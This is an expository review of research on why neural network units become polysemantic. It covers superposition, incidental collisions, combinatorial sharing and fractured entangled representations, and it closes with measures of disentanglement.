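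A network therefore has to divide limited capacity among its features. If each increase in a feature's capacity lowers the loss by less than the one before, the loss is lowest when a little more capacity would help equally for every feature that shares dimensions. If each increase lowers the loss by more than the one before, partly representing a feature is never worthwhile, so every feature gets either a whole dimension or none.

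Which of these applies depends on kurtosis, the measure of heavy tails that Elhage, Lasenby and Olah used to study the residual stream. Scherlis and colleagues worked this out for a network that has to compute the weighted sum of squares

y = Σ vᵢxᵢ²,

where vᵢ is the importance of feature *i*. The features are independent, with mean 0, variance 1 and kurtosis *k*. The network has fewer units than features. Each unit squares a weighted sum of the features, and the output adds up these squares and an offset. The expected squared error is then

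(*k* − 1) Σ (|**w**ᵢ|² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σ (**w**ᵢ · **w**ⱼ)²,

where the second sum runs over ordered pairs of different features. The first term measures how far each feature's weight is from its correct value. The second comes from products such as x₁x₂, which appear in the output although the target doesn't contain them. As *k* grows, the first term matters more, and it becomes worthwhile to accept some interference in order to represent more features.

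If *k* is above 3, the best allocation depends on a threshold λ, set so that the capacities add up to the number of units. A feature gets a full dimension if vᵢ is above λ and nothing if vᵢ is below 2λ/(*k* − 1). Between these limits, its capacity is

Cᵢ = ((*k* − 1)vᵢ/λ − 2)/(*k* − 3).

Suppose that *k* is 5 and a layer of two units has four features with importances 1, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2. The threshold λ is then 0.8, and the capacities are 1, 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The most important feature gets its own dimension, the next two share the other dimension unequally, and the network does not represent the last one.

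Features share units only if their kurtosis *k* is above 3, which means their tails are heavier than a bell curve's. Sparsity produces such tails. If a feature is zero except with probability *p*, and otherwise uniform over a range centred on zero, its kurtosis is 9/(5*p*), which is above 3 whenever *p* is below 0.6. With *p* = 0.05, the kurtosis is 36, and features share units if their importance is between about 0.06λ and λ.

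This threshold applies to one model with one loss, and it concerns feature directions rather than units. Rotating the units in this model doesn't change the sum of their squares, so the theory doesn't predict which units will be mixed. It does suggest that the task and the architecture affect how badly units mix features. In the networks of Elhage and colleagues, features often form small groups, such as opposite pairs, and the groups are orthogonal to one another. With suitable axes, each unit would mix only a few features. In the quadratic model, all the features that share form one large group, so units mix many of them whatever the axes. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, prove that once features in the toy model use up all the capacity, they must fall into orthogonal groups and be evenly spread within each group.

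### Features that occur together

So far the features have been independent, but real features are not. Elhage and colleagues also trained toy networks in which some features always appear together and others never do. Features that appear together tend to have orthogonal directions. If there isn't enough room for that, they lie side by side, and if there is even less room, the network merges them into something close to their sum. Features that never appear together tend to point in opposite directions.

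If real networks behave the same way, features that share a unit should rarely occur together, and separately trained networks should often pair the same features. The cat-and-car unit is consistent with the first prediction.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, used real text instead of artificial features. They recorded which of the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding common function words, appeared in chunks of 20 lines or paragraphs from Wikipedia, then trained the toy network to compress and reconstruct these lists. With this data, interference between related words was often helpful.

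Suppose the words "Lennon" and "McCartney" always occur together, and one unit represents both, each with a weight of 0.71. Each word then contributes 0.5 to its own reading and 0.5 to the other's. When both are present, each reading is correctly 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. If only one were present, its reading would be only 0.5, but by assumption that never happens. This solution is linear and works without a ReLU to remove interference.

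The trained networks did something similar with words about the Beatles. They reconstructed "Beatles" or a band member's surname very poorly when it was the only word in the list, but in real chunks of text their reconstructions explained more than half of the variance of these words. In 81% of the held-out chunks that contained "Beatles", the networks reconstructed the word better than when it appeared alone. The ReLU and a negative offset still helped by suppressing false readings when related words appeared without "Beatles".

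Prieto and colleagues call a feature linearly superposed if its direction overlaps with others and a linear decoder can still recover it. In a network with 800 units, the 522 most frequent words met this definition, where recovering a word meant explaining at least half of its variance. Another 4,073 words needed a nonlinear decoder. Most of the recoverable overlapping words therefore still depended on the kind of filtering that the earlier toy models describe.

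Narrow layers and weight decay favour the linear solution. If a network gives every word a direction of about length one and filters out the interference, its squared weights add up to roughly the number of words. If it uses only the *m* main patterns of co-occurrence, they add up to *m*. With 10,000 words and 200 units, the first total is 50 times the second. In a network with 200 units, the word directions clustered by topic. The clusters were weaker with 800 units, but adding weight decay brought them back.

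Unlike the mixture in the cat-and-car unit, this kind of sharing would group related words, and a researcher might reasonably describe the result as a single topic. Ivanov and colleagues similarly distinguish between incidental and structural interference. In incidental interference, unrelated features share dimensions because they rarely occur together, and it would make sense to undo the sharing. In structural interference, features overlap because they are related, and the overlap carries information about how they are related.

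Prieto and colleagues use a linear hidden layer, like that of the basic toy model, so their experiment concerns directions and does not show how individual units would respond. Their network only reconstructs lists of words, and they have no complete account of when each kind of sharing dominates.

### From toy models to real networks

The toy models show that a shortage of units can produce mixed units, and under what conditions, but not how much of the mixing in a trained image classifier or language model has this cause. Shi and colleagues report that no one has measured this share. Barez and colleagues describe superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and note that finding polysemantic units does not confirm it.

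Elhage and colleagues argue for the hypothesis partly on the grounds that it fits what researchers see in real networks. Clean and mixed units often coexist in one layer. In InceptionV1, the proportion of mixed units rises with depth, and deeper layers detect features such as floppy ears, which are rarer than the simple edges that early layers detect. Both observations agree with the toy models, but neither is strong evidence, because features could fail to align with individual units for other reasons and produce the same pattern. The team expects the coexistence of clean and mixed units to carry over to real networks, but is much less sure about the pentagons and other shapes.

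Shi and colleagues also describe a more quantitative comparison by Liu and others. If squared overlaps average about 1/*m*, as they do when many directions are evenly spread, the loss from interference should fall in proportion to 1/*m* as layers widen. Across a set of open language models, the fitted exponent was 0.91, close to the predicted 1. But Liu and others treated each token as a feature and examined only the final output weights, not the units inside the network. Other mechanisms might also produce a similar exponent.

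Another approach is to rule out explanations that don't involve a shortage of units. Ait Hou and Hwa did this by correcting for word detectors, which they argue should not count as evidence of superposition. The units that stayed flagged may not be due to superposition either, since the correction rules out only one alternative.

A direct measurement would need to establish how many features a real layer represents, how often each is present and how much each matters to the loss. Researchers choose these numbers in the toy models but don't know them for real networks. Sparse autoencoders produce candidate lists of features, but Barez and colleagues point out that such methods can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition, so finding them doesn't show that a layer uses it. A mixed unit doesn't necessarily indicate a shortage of room either, since units can also become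 mixed in layers with enough room for every feature.

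## Incidental polysemanticity: mixing when there is room to spare

Two features can end up on the same unit because both happened to start there, even if the layer has a unit for every feature. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues described this in a 2023 forum post, *Incidental polysemanticity*, and developed it in a 2024 workshop paper, *What Causes Polysemanticity?* They assume only random starting weights and something in training that concentrates each feature on a few units.

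### How a feature settles on one unit

Their network is the basic toy model of Elhage and colleagues without offsets, with *n* features and *m* units. In every training example, exactly one feature has the value 1 and all the others are 0. The loss also includes a penalty on activity, equal to λ times the sum of the units' absolute activations. If **w**ᵢ is the direction of feature *i* and wᵢₖ is its weight on unit *k*, the loss is

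L = Σᵢ [(1 − |**w**ᵢ|²)² + Σⱼ max(0, **w**ᵢ · **w**ⱼ)² + λ Σₖ |wᵢₖ|],

where *j* runs over the other features. The first term is lowest when each direction has length one, the second is interference, and the third is the penalty.

At the start, each feature has small random weights on all the units, and one of these weights happens to be the largest. Training then changes the weights in two ways. The first term makes each weight grow in proportion to its size, while the penalty shrinks every weight by the same amount. Ignoring interference and a constant factor, the size of a weight changes at the rate

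(1 − |**w**ᵢ|²) |wᵢₖ| − λ.

Suppose |**w**ᵢ|² is 0.95 and λ is 0.01. A weight of 0.5 then grows at a rate of 0.015, and a weight of 0.1 shrinks at a rate of 0.005. The break-even point is 0.2. As the small weights disappear, the direction's length gets closer to one and the break-even point rises, so more weights start to shrink. After a training time of about 1/λ, only one weight is left, usually the one that was largest at the start.

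Lecomte and colleagues report that noise in the units, as well as an activity penalty, can lead to incidental mixing. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, noise might also mix units in a different way, through dropout. Dropout switches off random units during training, which may cause a network to store features redundantly.

### Collisions between features

If "dog" and "airplane" both have their largest weight on the same unit, what happens next depends on the signs of those weights.

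If two features have weights of 0.8 and 0.6 on the same unit, the dot product of their directions is 0.48 once their other weights reach zero. Each feature then produces a false reading of the other, and training shrinks both weights, the smaller one faster. One or both soon reach zero, so at least one feature has to be represented by another unit. Lecomte and colleagues call this a malign collision.

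With weights of 0.8 and −0.6, the dot product is −0.48. The final ReLU turns this false reading into 0, so nothing pushes the features apart, and the weights grow to about 1 and −1. This benign collision leaves the unit mixed. Giving each feature its own unit would leave the loss unchanged, since both arrangements give correct readings and have a penalty of λ per feature.

The number of mixed units follows from a simple count. Two features have their largest starting weight on the same unit with probability 1/*m*, and there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of features, so the expected number of collisions is

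*n*(*n* − 1)/2*m*.

With 100 features and 1,000 units, this is about 5. Half of the collisions should involve opposite signs, which leaves two or three mixed units, although 900 units would have been enough to spare. For 256 features, the formula gives the following:

| Units | Expected collisions | Expected mixed units | Features that share a unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 128 | 64 | 50% |
| 1,024 | 32 | 16 | 12% |
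| 4,096 | 8 | 4 | 3% |

Lecomte and colleagues trained networks with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 units. As predicted, the number of mixed units fell in proportion to 1/*m*, and the estimated total of about *n*²/4*m* was fairly accurate. But the theory behind the count is incomplete. The derivation of how features concentrate on one unit leaves out interference, and the team could not calculate how often the largest starting weight stays the largest. A feature that leaves a unit after a malign collision may then collide with another feature elsewhere.

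The hidden units in this model are linear, so their activations can be negative. A ReLU unit cannot represent one feature with positive activations and another with negative ones, and the cat-and-car unit is active for both cats and cars. Lecomte and colleagues suggest that a collision could also be harmless if two features never occur in the same context and the rest of the layer shows which context applies. This kind of collision would fit the cat-and-car unit better, but their main experiment does not test it.

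### If the features sometimes occur together

A commenter on the forum post objected that the result probably depends on the training data. A benign collision does no harm because no example contains two features, but if a dog and an airplane appeared together, they would cancel out. The commenter predicted that mixing would fall sharply if each feature appeared independently with reasonable probability, and might disappear if features were common enough and training long enough.

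One of the post's authors agreed that the assumption matters but said it was fairly realistic because most pairs of unrelated features rarely occur together. They expected the concentration on single units to dominate in most cases. Neither side reported an experiment that varied how often features occur together.

A rough calculation suggests that both could be right. Suppose that dog and airplane share a unit, that each is present with probability *p*, and that dog acquires a small weight ε on an unused unit. When both are present, this raises the dog reading by only ε², because the network uses the new weight twice, once to write the feature and once to read it. The expected squared error falls by at most about 2*p*²ε², while the penalty rises by about λ*p*ε. For very small ε, the penalty rises more than the error falls, so the new weight shrinks back to zero and the features keep sharing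 a unit.

For its benefit to outweigh its penalty, the new weight must exceed at least λ/(2*p*). With λ = 0.001 and *p* = 0.05, this threshold is only 0.01, and random variation in training might produce a weight that large. If the features are 20 times rarer, the threshold is 0.2. Common features should therefore separate more easily than rare ones. They might also separate earlier in training, before their smaller weights have disappeared.

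Frequent co-occurrence of features does not always favour separating them. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) finds that it leads sparse autoencoders, which have to describe activations with few active latents, to learn latents that combine features.

The commenter also asked why the model needs the activity penalty, since without it every unit should have some weight for every feature. The author replied that without the penalty one could rotate the hidden layer freely, so asking which features share a unit would mean little. The penalty gives this model its privileged basis. Most networks have no such penalty, and Lecomte and colleagues left open whether features concentrate on single units in the same way when a nonlinearity makes the axes special.

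### Shared units in networks that learn logical formulas

In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) found shared units in a ReLU layer whose inputs do occur together. Their small network had 16 binary inputs and 16 hidden units. The inputs formed eight fixed pairs, and the network had to report whether both inputs in at least one pair were 1. Each training example had two to six inputs set to 1.

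Eight units are enough to detect the eight pairs cleanly, with one unit for each pair. For example, a unit that computes max(0, x₃ + x₁₁ − 1) is active only if both inputs are 1. The output had no offset of its own, but a ninth unit with constant activation could supply one, leaving seven spare.

In the trained network that Adler and colleagues present as typical, however, the pair x₃ and x₁₁ had positive weights on six units that raise the output. Other pairs had sets of four or five units that overlapped with these six, and one unit responded to four of the eight pairs. The pairs were still distinguishable because their sets overlapped only partly. For example, if x₃ and x₄ are both 1, they jointly activate only two of the six units, because they belong to different pairs. They also activate a unit that lowers the output. That unit responds much less to x₃ and x₁₁ together, because its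 weights for them have opposite signs.

The random collisions that Lecomte and colleagues describe cannot account for this much sharing. For eight features and 16 units, their formula predicts 1.75 collisions and fewer than one mixed unit. Their mechanism also requires the pairs to concentrate on single units, which didn't happen in this network.

Adler and colleagues propose that gradient descent is more likely to reach a solution with overlapping sets of units, and then stay there, because there are far more such solutions than ones with separate sets. A unit that may serve at most one of eight pairs has nine options, including serving none, while a unit that may serve any combination of pairs has 256. For 16 units, there are about 2 × 10¹⁵ arrangements in which each unit serves at most one pair, out of about 3 × 10³⁸ in total.

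However, most of those arrangements would not solve the task, and the number of solutions of each kind does not determine how likely training is to reach them. Adler and colleagues offer the explanation as a hypothesis that needs more evidence. Another possible explanation is that using several units for each pair helps the network distinguish the correct signal from interference. If eight pairs use about five units each, that makes about 40 assignments across 16 units, so some units must serve several pairs.

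A larger experiment shows that units can be shared even when a network has many to spare. Adler and colleagues trained networks to detect groups of four inputs. With four groups and 64 hidden units, an average of 14 units per group both raised the output and had positive weights for all four of the group's inputs. Random weights would produce about two. Only about half of the 64 units raise the output, which is too few for each group to have 14 of its own, so many units must have served more than one group. This count uses only the signs of the weights, so it may include units that respond to a group only weakly.

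The sharing also began early. In a network with 32 units and four groups, the number of these matches rose quickly, then levelled off after the second pass through the training data, when the error was still about 55%. The later improvement came mainly from units that lower the output.

### What more units should change

If units are mixed only because the layer is too small, the mixing should disappear once the layer is wide enough for every feature. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Stevinson and others that fits this prediction. When a small classifier had as many hidden dimensions as classes, the learned class directions became orthogonal. However, this result does not show whether those directions lie along the axes.

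Collisions should become gradually less common as the layer widens. Each doubling of the width halves the expected number of mixed units, which falls below one only when *m* exceeds about *n*²/4. For 4,096 features, a layer with 4,096 units would have about 1,000 mixed units, and it would take about 4.2 million units to bring the expected number down to one. A layer as wide as its number of features is conceivable, though it would need a lot of computing resources, but a layer wide enough to eliminate collisions is not. The combinatorial explanation doesn't give such a precise prediction, but it gives no reason to expect mixing to stop at any particular width.

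The available experiments do not settle the question. In the toy networks of *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022), wider layers had more clean units, but the proportion of clean units was highest with one unit per feature. The lower proportion in wider layers does not necessarily mean that features collided, since a layer with more units than features has no new features for the extra units to represent. Shi and colleagues report that Kong and others reduced mixing by splitting units into sparser ones without increasing the number of nonzero weights. Accuracy improved most where units had represented many features, which suggests that sharing had reduced accuracy there, since undoing harmless sharing would have helped little.

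Retraining a network from different random weights would be another test. In a layer of 1,000 units, two given features should share a unit by chance in only about one run in 1,000. If they share one repeatedly, chance is a poor explanation, and the data or the task must favour the pairing.

Lecomte and colleagues also suggest a possible remedy for a single mixed unit, though they report no test of it. A researcher would replace the unit with two copies, halve their outgoing weights so that the network's output stays the same, add a little noise to their incoming weights, and continue training. If the features shared the unit only by accident, each copy might come to represent one of them.

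## Fracture and entanglement: two networks that draw the same picture

Chance collisions can leave units mixed after training, even in a layer with room for clean ones. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes a broader kind of disorder in how a whole network computes. The paper calls a representation fractured if the network computes one concept in several disconnected places, and entangled if things that should be independent affect each other. For example, an image generator would be entangled if the units that change a person's hair colour also changed the leaves in the background. The paper's hypothesis is that training towards a fixed objective, usually by gradient descent, tends to produce a fractured entangled representation (FER). The opposite is a unified factored representation (UFR), in which the network computes each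 concept once and keeps independent concepts apart.

The word "entangled" has another meaning in research on disentangled representations. *Disentangling Representations Through Multi-Task Learning* (Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel, 2025) describes a disentangled representation as one that isolates factors of variation along approximately orthogonal directions. This definition concerns activations and doesn't specify how, or how many times, the network computes each factor, so a fractured network could still have disentangled activations in some layer. Kumar and colleagues look for fracture by changing a network's weights, while work on disentanglement usually changes its inputs or activations.

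### One pair of eyes, computed once or twice

Suppose a network has to draw two spots, one at a horizontal position of 0.5 and the other at −0.5. Let s(t) = max(0, 1 − 5|t|), a bump that is 1 at t = 0 and vanishes once t is 0.2 or more away from zero. A unified network could compute

s(|x| − 0.5),

and a fractured one could compute

s(x − 0.5) + s(x + 0.5).

The two formulas agree for every x, so the pictures are identical. If 0.5 becomes 0.6 in the unified formula, both spots move outwards. Making the same change in one place in the fractured formula moves only one spot. The fractured network also becomes entangled if the unit for the left spot draws a streak across the jaw and another unit subtracts it. The picture stays the same, but any change to just one of those two units makes the streak visible.

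Fracture alone does not make units polysemantic. A unit for the left spot and a unit for the right spot each have one clear meaning. A polysemantic unit could also occur without fracture, as when a network has a cat-and-car unit but detects cats in only one part of its circuitry. Entanglement is closer to polysemanticity, since a unit that draws both a spot and a streak is mixed. Kumar and colleagues suggest that superposition and polysemanticity are likely consequences of fractured, entangled circuitry. But the toy models of superposition produce mixed units because they have more features than dimensions, and they store each feature only once. *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, explicitly avoids claiming that polysemanticity goes together with FER.

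### A bred skull and a trained copy

Researchers can usually see only a small sample of the inputs that activate a unit. Kumar and colleagues avoided this problem by studying networks that each draw a single picture. The network receives the coordinates of one pixel and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Running it on every pixel produces the picture. Plotting a hidden unit's activation at every pixel produces a second picture, which shows the unit's response to every input.

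One of their networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A user saw 15 pictures and picked one or more as parents. NEAT, an evolutionary algorithm, then randomly altered the parents' networks to make the next 15. NEAT started from very small networks and occasionally added a unit or a connection. Users had no set target, and anyone could continue from a picture someone else had published. One such line of descent produced a picture of a skull.

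The bred network had irregular wiring, with connections that skipped layers. Kumar and colleagues converted it into an ordinary layered network that performs the same computation, using extra units to pass values unchanged through the skipped layers. They then gave the same layers new random weights and trained them by gradient descent to reproduce the skull, for 100,000 steps on all 256 × 256 pixels. The trained network's picture looks identical to the original. A shortage of units cannot explain any disorder inside the trained network, because the bred solution fits into the same layers.

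### Comparing units and weights

The bred network has only 24 distinct unit maps. Left-right symmetry appears in its early layers and persists, and different units correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the copy, the two sides don't match in any of the 12 layers before the output. Its maps show irregular, finely detailed patterns, many of which look little like a skull.

There are few distinct maps partly because the conversion added units that only repeat earlier values. The copy was trained from random weights, and nothing in that training favored using those units in the same way. The symmetry is better evidence because the conversion did not create it.

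Kumar and colleagues also varied one weight at a time over a range and redrew the picture at each value. In the bred network, one weight controlled how far the mouth opened and another made the skull wink. The picture remained a recognisable skull. Varying weights in the copy broke the symmetry and distorted the picture in ways with no obvious meaning.

The same contrast appeared in two other Picbreeder pictures. The bred butterfly was symmetric from early on, while its copy built the left and right wings separately. The bred apple had separate units for the stem, the body and the background, and one weight only swung the stem. In the copy, weights that changed the apple's size also changed the stem. Copies that used only ReLU units, instead of Picbreeder's mixture of functions such as sines and bell curves, were also disordered. In the ReLU skull, many maps showed a skull shape overlaid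 with fine patterns that cancelled out by the time they reached the output.

The team chose which sweeps to display and tried to pick ones that showed each network favorably but were still representative of most sweeps. They published the rest, so readers can check the selection. But they did not score the sweeps or ask outside raters to compare them, so the conclusion depends on judging pictures by eye.

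### Could a rotation explain the disorder?

The copy might contain orderly features that don't line up with individual units, in which case its unit maps would make its representation look less orderly than it is. To check this, Kumar and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the orthogonal directions along which a layer's activations vary most, and drew a map for each one. These maps were slightly more orderly than the unit maps but still far less orderly than the bred network's.

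This test covers only one rotation of each layer, and it can mislead in both directions. If several features vary by equal amounts, principal components can be arbitrary mixtures of them. The test could also make a fractured network look unified. In the two-spot example, adding the activations of the left and right units gives a perfectly symmetric map, even though the network still computes the spots separately.

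Their other check works without finding the right rotation. They moved a random column of a weight matrix along a random direction, which is equivalent to changing a single weight after a random rotation. If the copy were just a rotated version of an orderly network, such changes should affect it much as they affect the bred network. But the bred network's skull again changed in meaningful ways and stayed symmetric, while the copy's skull became distorted.

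This is better evidence against a rotation, but it is incomplete because the test randomises the axes on only one side of the matrix. Each column still belongs to a single unit. The networks' nonlinearities also count against a rotation, because they give the layers a privileged basis. A simple rotation is therefore unlikely to be the explanation, but the copy could still be organised in some way that neither check would reveal.

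### Why the bred network might be orderly

Kumar and colleagues think the order of discovery matters. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th iterations, before anything looked like a face, and later pictures inherited it. Gradient descent fitted its network directly to the finished skull, with no simpler symmetric picture to build on.

They cite an earlier experiment by Woolley and Stanley in support. When NEAT evolved networks towards Picbreeder images as fixed targets, without people selecting images along the way, the networks had more units and connections than the originals. This suggests that a fixed target matters more than the choice between evolution and gradient descent. The evidence is indirect, though, because a larger network is not necessarily fractured.

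Human selection could also account for much of the contrast. People like symmetric, recognisable pictures, and Picbreeder users chose among pictures made by randomly altering a network's weights. If most alterations ruined a picture, its descendants would seldom be chosen, so breeding favours networks whose pictures stay recognisable when the weights change. The weight sweeps measure almost exactly this property, and the copy's training did not reward it. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of Picbreeder in which vision-language models, which process images and text, replace the users. Comparing its networks with the originals could help separate the effect of human taste from the effect of having no target. However, the project aimed to recreate Picbreeder's conditions, not necessarily the quality of its representations.

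The two networks also differ in their wiring. They have the same layers, but the bred network uses few of the possible connections and the copy can use all of them. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the sparse wiring of a bred network, randomised its other weights and trained it by gradient descent. Many of the resulting unit maps were symmetric, but the result was fragile and less orderly than the original. Kumar and colleagues had tried something similar with the wiring the skull network had before its conversion to layers, and all three runs got stuck without reproducing the picture.

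Do and colleagues then tried to find good wiring without copying it from Picbreeder. They compared the maps of the units in each layer, removed one unit from each pair with very similar maps, retrained the network and repeated the process. In one case this reduced 5,477 weights to 343, and the remaining maps were clearer and more symmetric. To score each network, they slightly changed one nonzero weight at a time and asked a vision-language model whether the picture still showed the same object. The score is the fraction of weights for which it did. With the same number of weights, networks pruned by three standard methods scored 0 for all three pictures, while those pruned by similarity always scored above 0. Which connections remain therefore seems to matter more than how many.

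The score also depended on depth. When they added or removed up to three layers, it peaked at a particular depth and fell quickly on either side, and the best depth differed between pictures. But the score measures how well a picture tolerates changes, so a weight with almost no effect would pass the test without representing anything clearly.

In another experiment, Do and colleagues gave small ReLU networks three on-off inputs, each of which switched one pattern of stripes on or off in the output. They counted a run as successful if the active units in the first hidden layer mostly followed one input each. Success was most common with six units per layer and became rarer as layers widened. In the collision model of Lecomte and colleagues, widening a layer reduces mixing, but that model includes an activity penalty that these networks lacked.

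Do and colleagues explain the result by arguing that solutions with separate units make up a shrinking share of all solutions as networks grow. They also say this share approaches 1 at the best width and depth, which would force training to find such a solution. Their calculation for three patterns gives a share of only 0.0026 at that width and depth, so the argument doesn't explain why training succeeds.

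### From one picture to a language model

The skull task does little to encourage a network to represent symmetry. The network learns only one skull, and training covers every pixel, so drawing the two sides separately doesn't reduce accuracy. Kumar and colleagues say that a network trained on many skulls might come to represent symmetry once, or might become fractured in more places, but they leave this experiment to future work. When Do and colleagues trained one network to draw three pictures, their pruning method no longer produced clean units. That experiment doesn't settle the question, because a network needs to see several skulls to learn a general rule about them.

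For language models, Kumar and colleagues use inconsistent behaviour as part of their evidence. GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but gave a wrong total for three chickens, two ducks and four geese every time. They take this as a sign that the model had separate ways of adding for different objects. In 2025, GPT-4o could draw an extra thumb on a man's hand but not on an ape's.

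Behaviour alone can't settle whether a model is fractured. Such failures have other possible explanations. A model could have a single procedure for adding and still fail if it represented the numbers less accurately in sentences about animals. It could also have a general notion of an extra thumb but be bad at drawing ape hands. Success is equally hard to interpret, because the copied skull shows that a network can produce perfect output even when its internal representation is disordered. GPT-4 added the animals correctly, which Kumar and colleagues say could reflect either a unified procedure or better coverage by separate ones.

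Studies of what happens inside models are more informative. Kumar and colleagues cite work on a transformer trained to predict moves in Othello. The model tracked the board using many narrow rules, whereas a person would use one rule for the whole board. One of the model's rules applied only if a disc had just landed on a particular square and two particular neighbouring squares were occupied.

But some of this duplication may be unavoidable. The skull network processes one pixel at a time, so it can reuse the same units for both sides of the picture. A transformer layer that updates many squares of a board in one pass cannot apply the same few units to each square in turn. Even the tidiest solution the architecture allows may therefore need a separate copy of the rule for each square.

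Sheppard and colleagues describe the evidence on large models as mixed. They cite a result in which GPT-5 followed instructions 18.3% less well when a prompt was changed without altering its meaning. Against this, they cite the orderly shapes found in language models' activations for days of the week, colours and counting. They suggest that models may have unified representations of well-covered topics and fractured representations of sparsely covered ones. Thomas's case for FER is theoretical and adds no experiments.

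### Rewarding regular units

Kumar and colleagues had speculated that avoiding FER might require a search without a fixed target, as on Picbreeder. Sheppard and colleagues instead kept gradient descent and added a term to the loss. They train a second network, which they call a unified factored organizer (UFO), alongside the main one. It is an autoencoder that has to squeeze the main network's activations through a very narrow layer and reconstruct them. The main network then minimises

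L = L_task + λ · (1/*Kn*) Σ |**r**ₖ − **r**′ₖ|²,

where **r**ₖ lists the activations of unit *k* on *n* inputs, **r**′ₖ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of that list, *K* is the number of units, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Each list is first rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1, so the network cannot lower the penalty just by shrinking its activations. In another version, each list contains the activations of a whole layer on one input.

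If the autoencoder learned to reconstruct everything, it would adapt to irregular units and stop pushing them to become regular. Sheppard and colleagues therefore update it only on the activations it already reconstructs best. In one experiment with the butterfly, they used the best-reconstructed quarter of each unit's pixels. The autoencoder had to summarise each unit's 65,536-pixel map in two numbers, with the help of labels for the unit's layer and type.

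In successful runs, more of the unit maps were symmetric and showed recognisable parts of the butterfly than in an ordinary copy trained without the penalty. But the results varied with the random seed, and some runs reproduced the butterfly poorly. Even the successful networks drew its small body slightly less accurately. The ordinary copy also had a few symmetric units, so it was not completely disordered.

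When the autoencoder compressed one unit at a time, many units ended up with nearly the same map, because the loss favours a simple map for each unit but does not require different units to do different things. The networks became more regular, but that does not make them unified or factored. Sheppard and colleagues did not sweep the weights of these networks, which would have been the most direct comparison with the bred butterfly. They mention a 2026 undergraduate thesis by Kevin Xu that applies total variation, a measure of how much neighbouring pixels differ, to the activations of picture-drawing networks. This measure could replace some of the judging by eye, though smooth maps are not necessarily meaningful.

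They also tested whether regular representations help a network generalise. They trained a small transformer on division modulo 97, where 1 divided by 2 is 49 because 2 × 49 = 98, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97. The training data was half of the 9,312 possible problems. Transformers often fit the training problems of such a task long before they can solve the others, which is called grokking, or delayed generalisation. In one typical run with weight decay, the transformer fitted the training problems in under 1,000 steps but needed about 79,000 to solve the rest.

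The table shows the median number of steps, across eight runs, that the transformer needed to reach 99% accuracy on the held-out problems. Attention weights determine how much a transformer draws on each earlier token.

| What the autoencoder compressed | Steps with weight decay | Steps without weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no autoencoder) | 98,000 | 1,255,000 |
| One unit across many problems | 48,000 | Only one run succeeded |
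| One attention weight across many problems | 8,000 | 11,000 |
| A layer's units on one problem | 31,000 | 66,000 |
| A layer's attention weights on one problem | 13,000 | 16,000 |

The largest improvement with weight decay came from making attention weights regular, which cut learning from 98,000 steps to 8,000, about a twelvefold speedup. Applying the penalty to units made learning only two to three times faster. Part of that gain did not depend on learning regularities, since an autoencoder with fixed random weights cut learning to 41,000 steps when it compressed a layer's units. But when applied to single attention weights, a fixed autoencoder nearly always prevented the transformer from generalising within 150,000 steps.

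These figures count training steps and exclude the compute needed to train and run the autoencoder. Sheppard and colleagues also tuned the autoencoder's settings by trial and error. They chose a weight decay that made the baseline generalise reliably in about 100,000 steps, so a baseline tuned for speed might have narrowed the gap.

The experiment supports the part of the hypothesis that links regular representations to generalisation. It also weakens the case that good representations require a search without a target, since gradient descent with a suitable penalty produced more regular ones. It provides little evidence that ordinary training inevitably leads to FER. In the transformer trained with weight decay alone, regular patterns also formed gradually in the units and were clear by the time it generalised.

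Sheppard and colleagues also did not measure whether the penalty made units less polysemantic. A unit can respond to x and y in a perfectly regular pattern and still combine several features, and the autoencoder would not penalise it for that.

A more direct test would compare what bred networks and their copies can learn next. Sheppard and colleagues cite a forthcoming report by Lehman and Stanley, *Unified factored representations resist catastrophic forgetting*, as evidence that Picbreeder networks are well suited to continual learning. Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a network learns something new. Lehman and Stanley also co-wrote the original paper and the follow-up, so an independent replication would be especially useful.

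## How the mixing of a unit is measured

To test whether a penalty like that of Sheppard and colleagues makes units less polysemantic, researchers would need a measure of mixing, and there is no standard one. If they knew a layer's feature directions, they could compare each unit's axis with those directions. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* points out that these directions are not available in real models, so researchers rely on indirect measures. Some of these require a complete list of the quantities that generate the data, while others require only a collection of images or text.

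### Data with known factors

The most direct measures use data with known factors of variation, such as computer-generated pictures with labels for each object's size and colour. In *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, Eastwood and Williams (2018) train a model to predict each factor from all the units, and record how much each prediction relies on each unit. If Rᵢⱼ is the importance of unit *i* for factor *j*, then pᵢⱼ = Rᵢⱼ / Σₖ Rᵢₖ is factor *j*'s share of the unit's total importance. The disentanglement score of unit *i* is

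Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log pᵢⱼ,

where the base of the logarithm is the number of factors. The score is 1 if the unit matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. The score for a whole layer is an average that weights each unit by its total importance, so unused units hardly count.

The mutual information gap, which Chen, Li and colleagues also introduced in 2018, starts from the factors instead. Mutual information measures how many bits a unit's activation reveals about a factor. For each factor *j*, let I₁ⱼ be the mutual information of the most informative unit and I₂ⱼ that of the runner-up. With *K* factors, the gap is

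MIG = (1/*K*) Σⱼ (I₁ⱼ − I₂ⱼ)/Hⱼ,

where Hⱼ is the factor's entropy, the number of bits needed to specify it completely.

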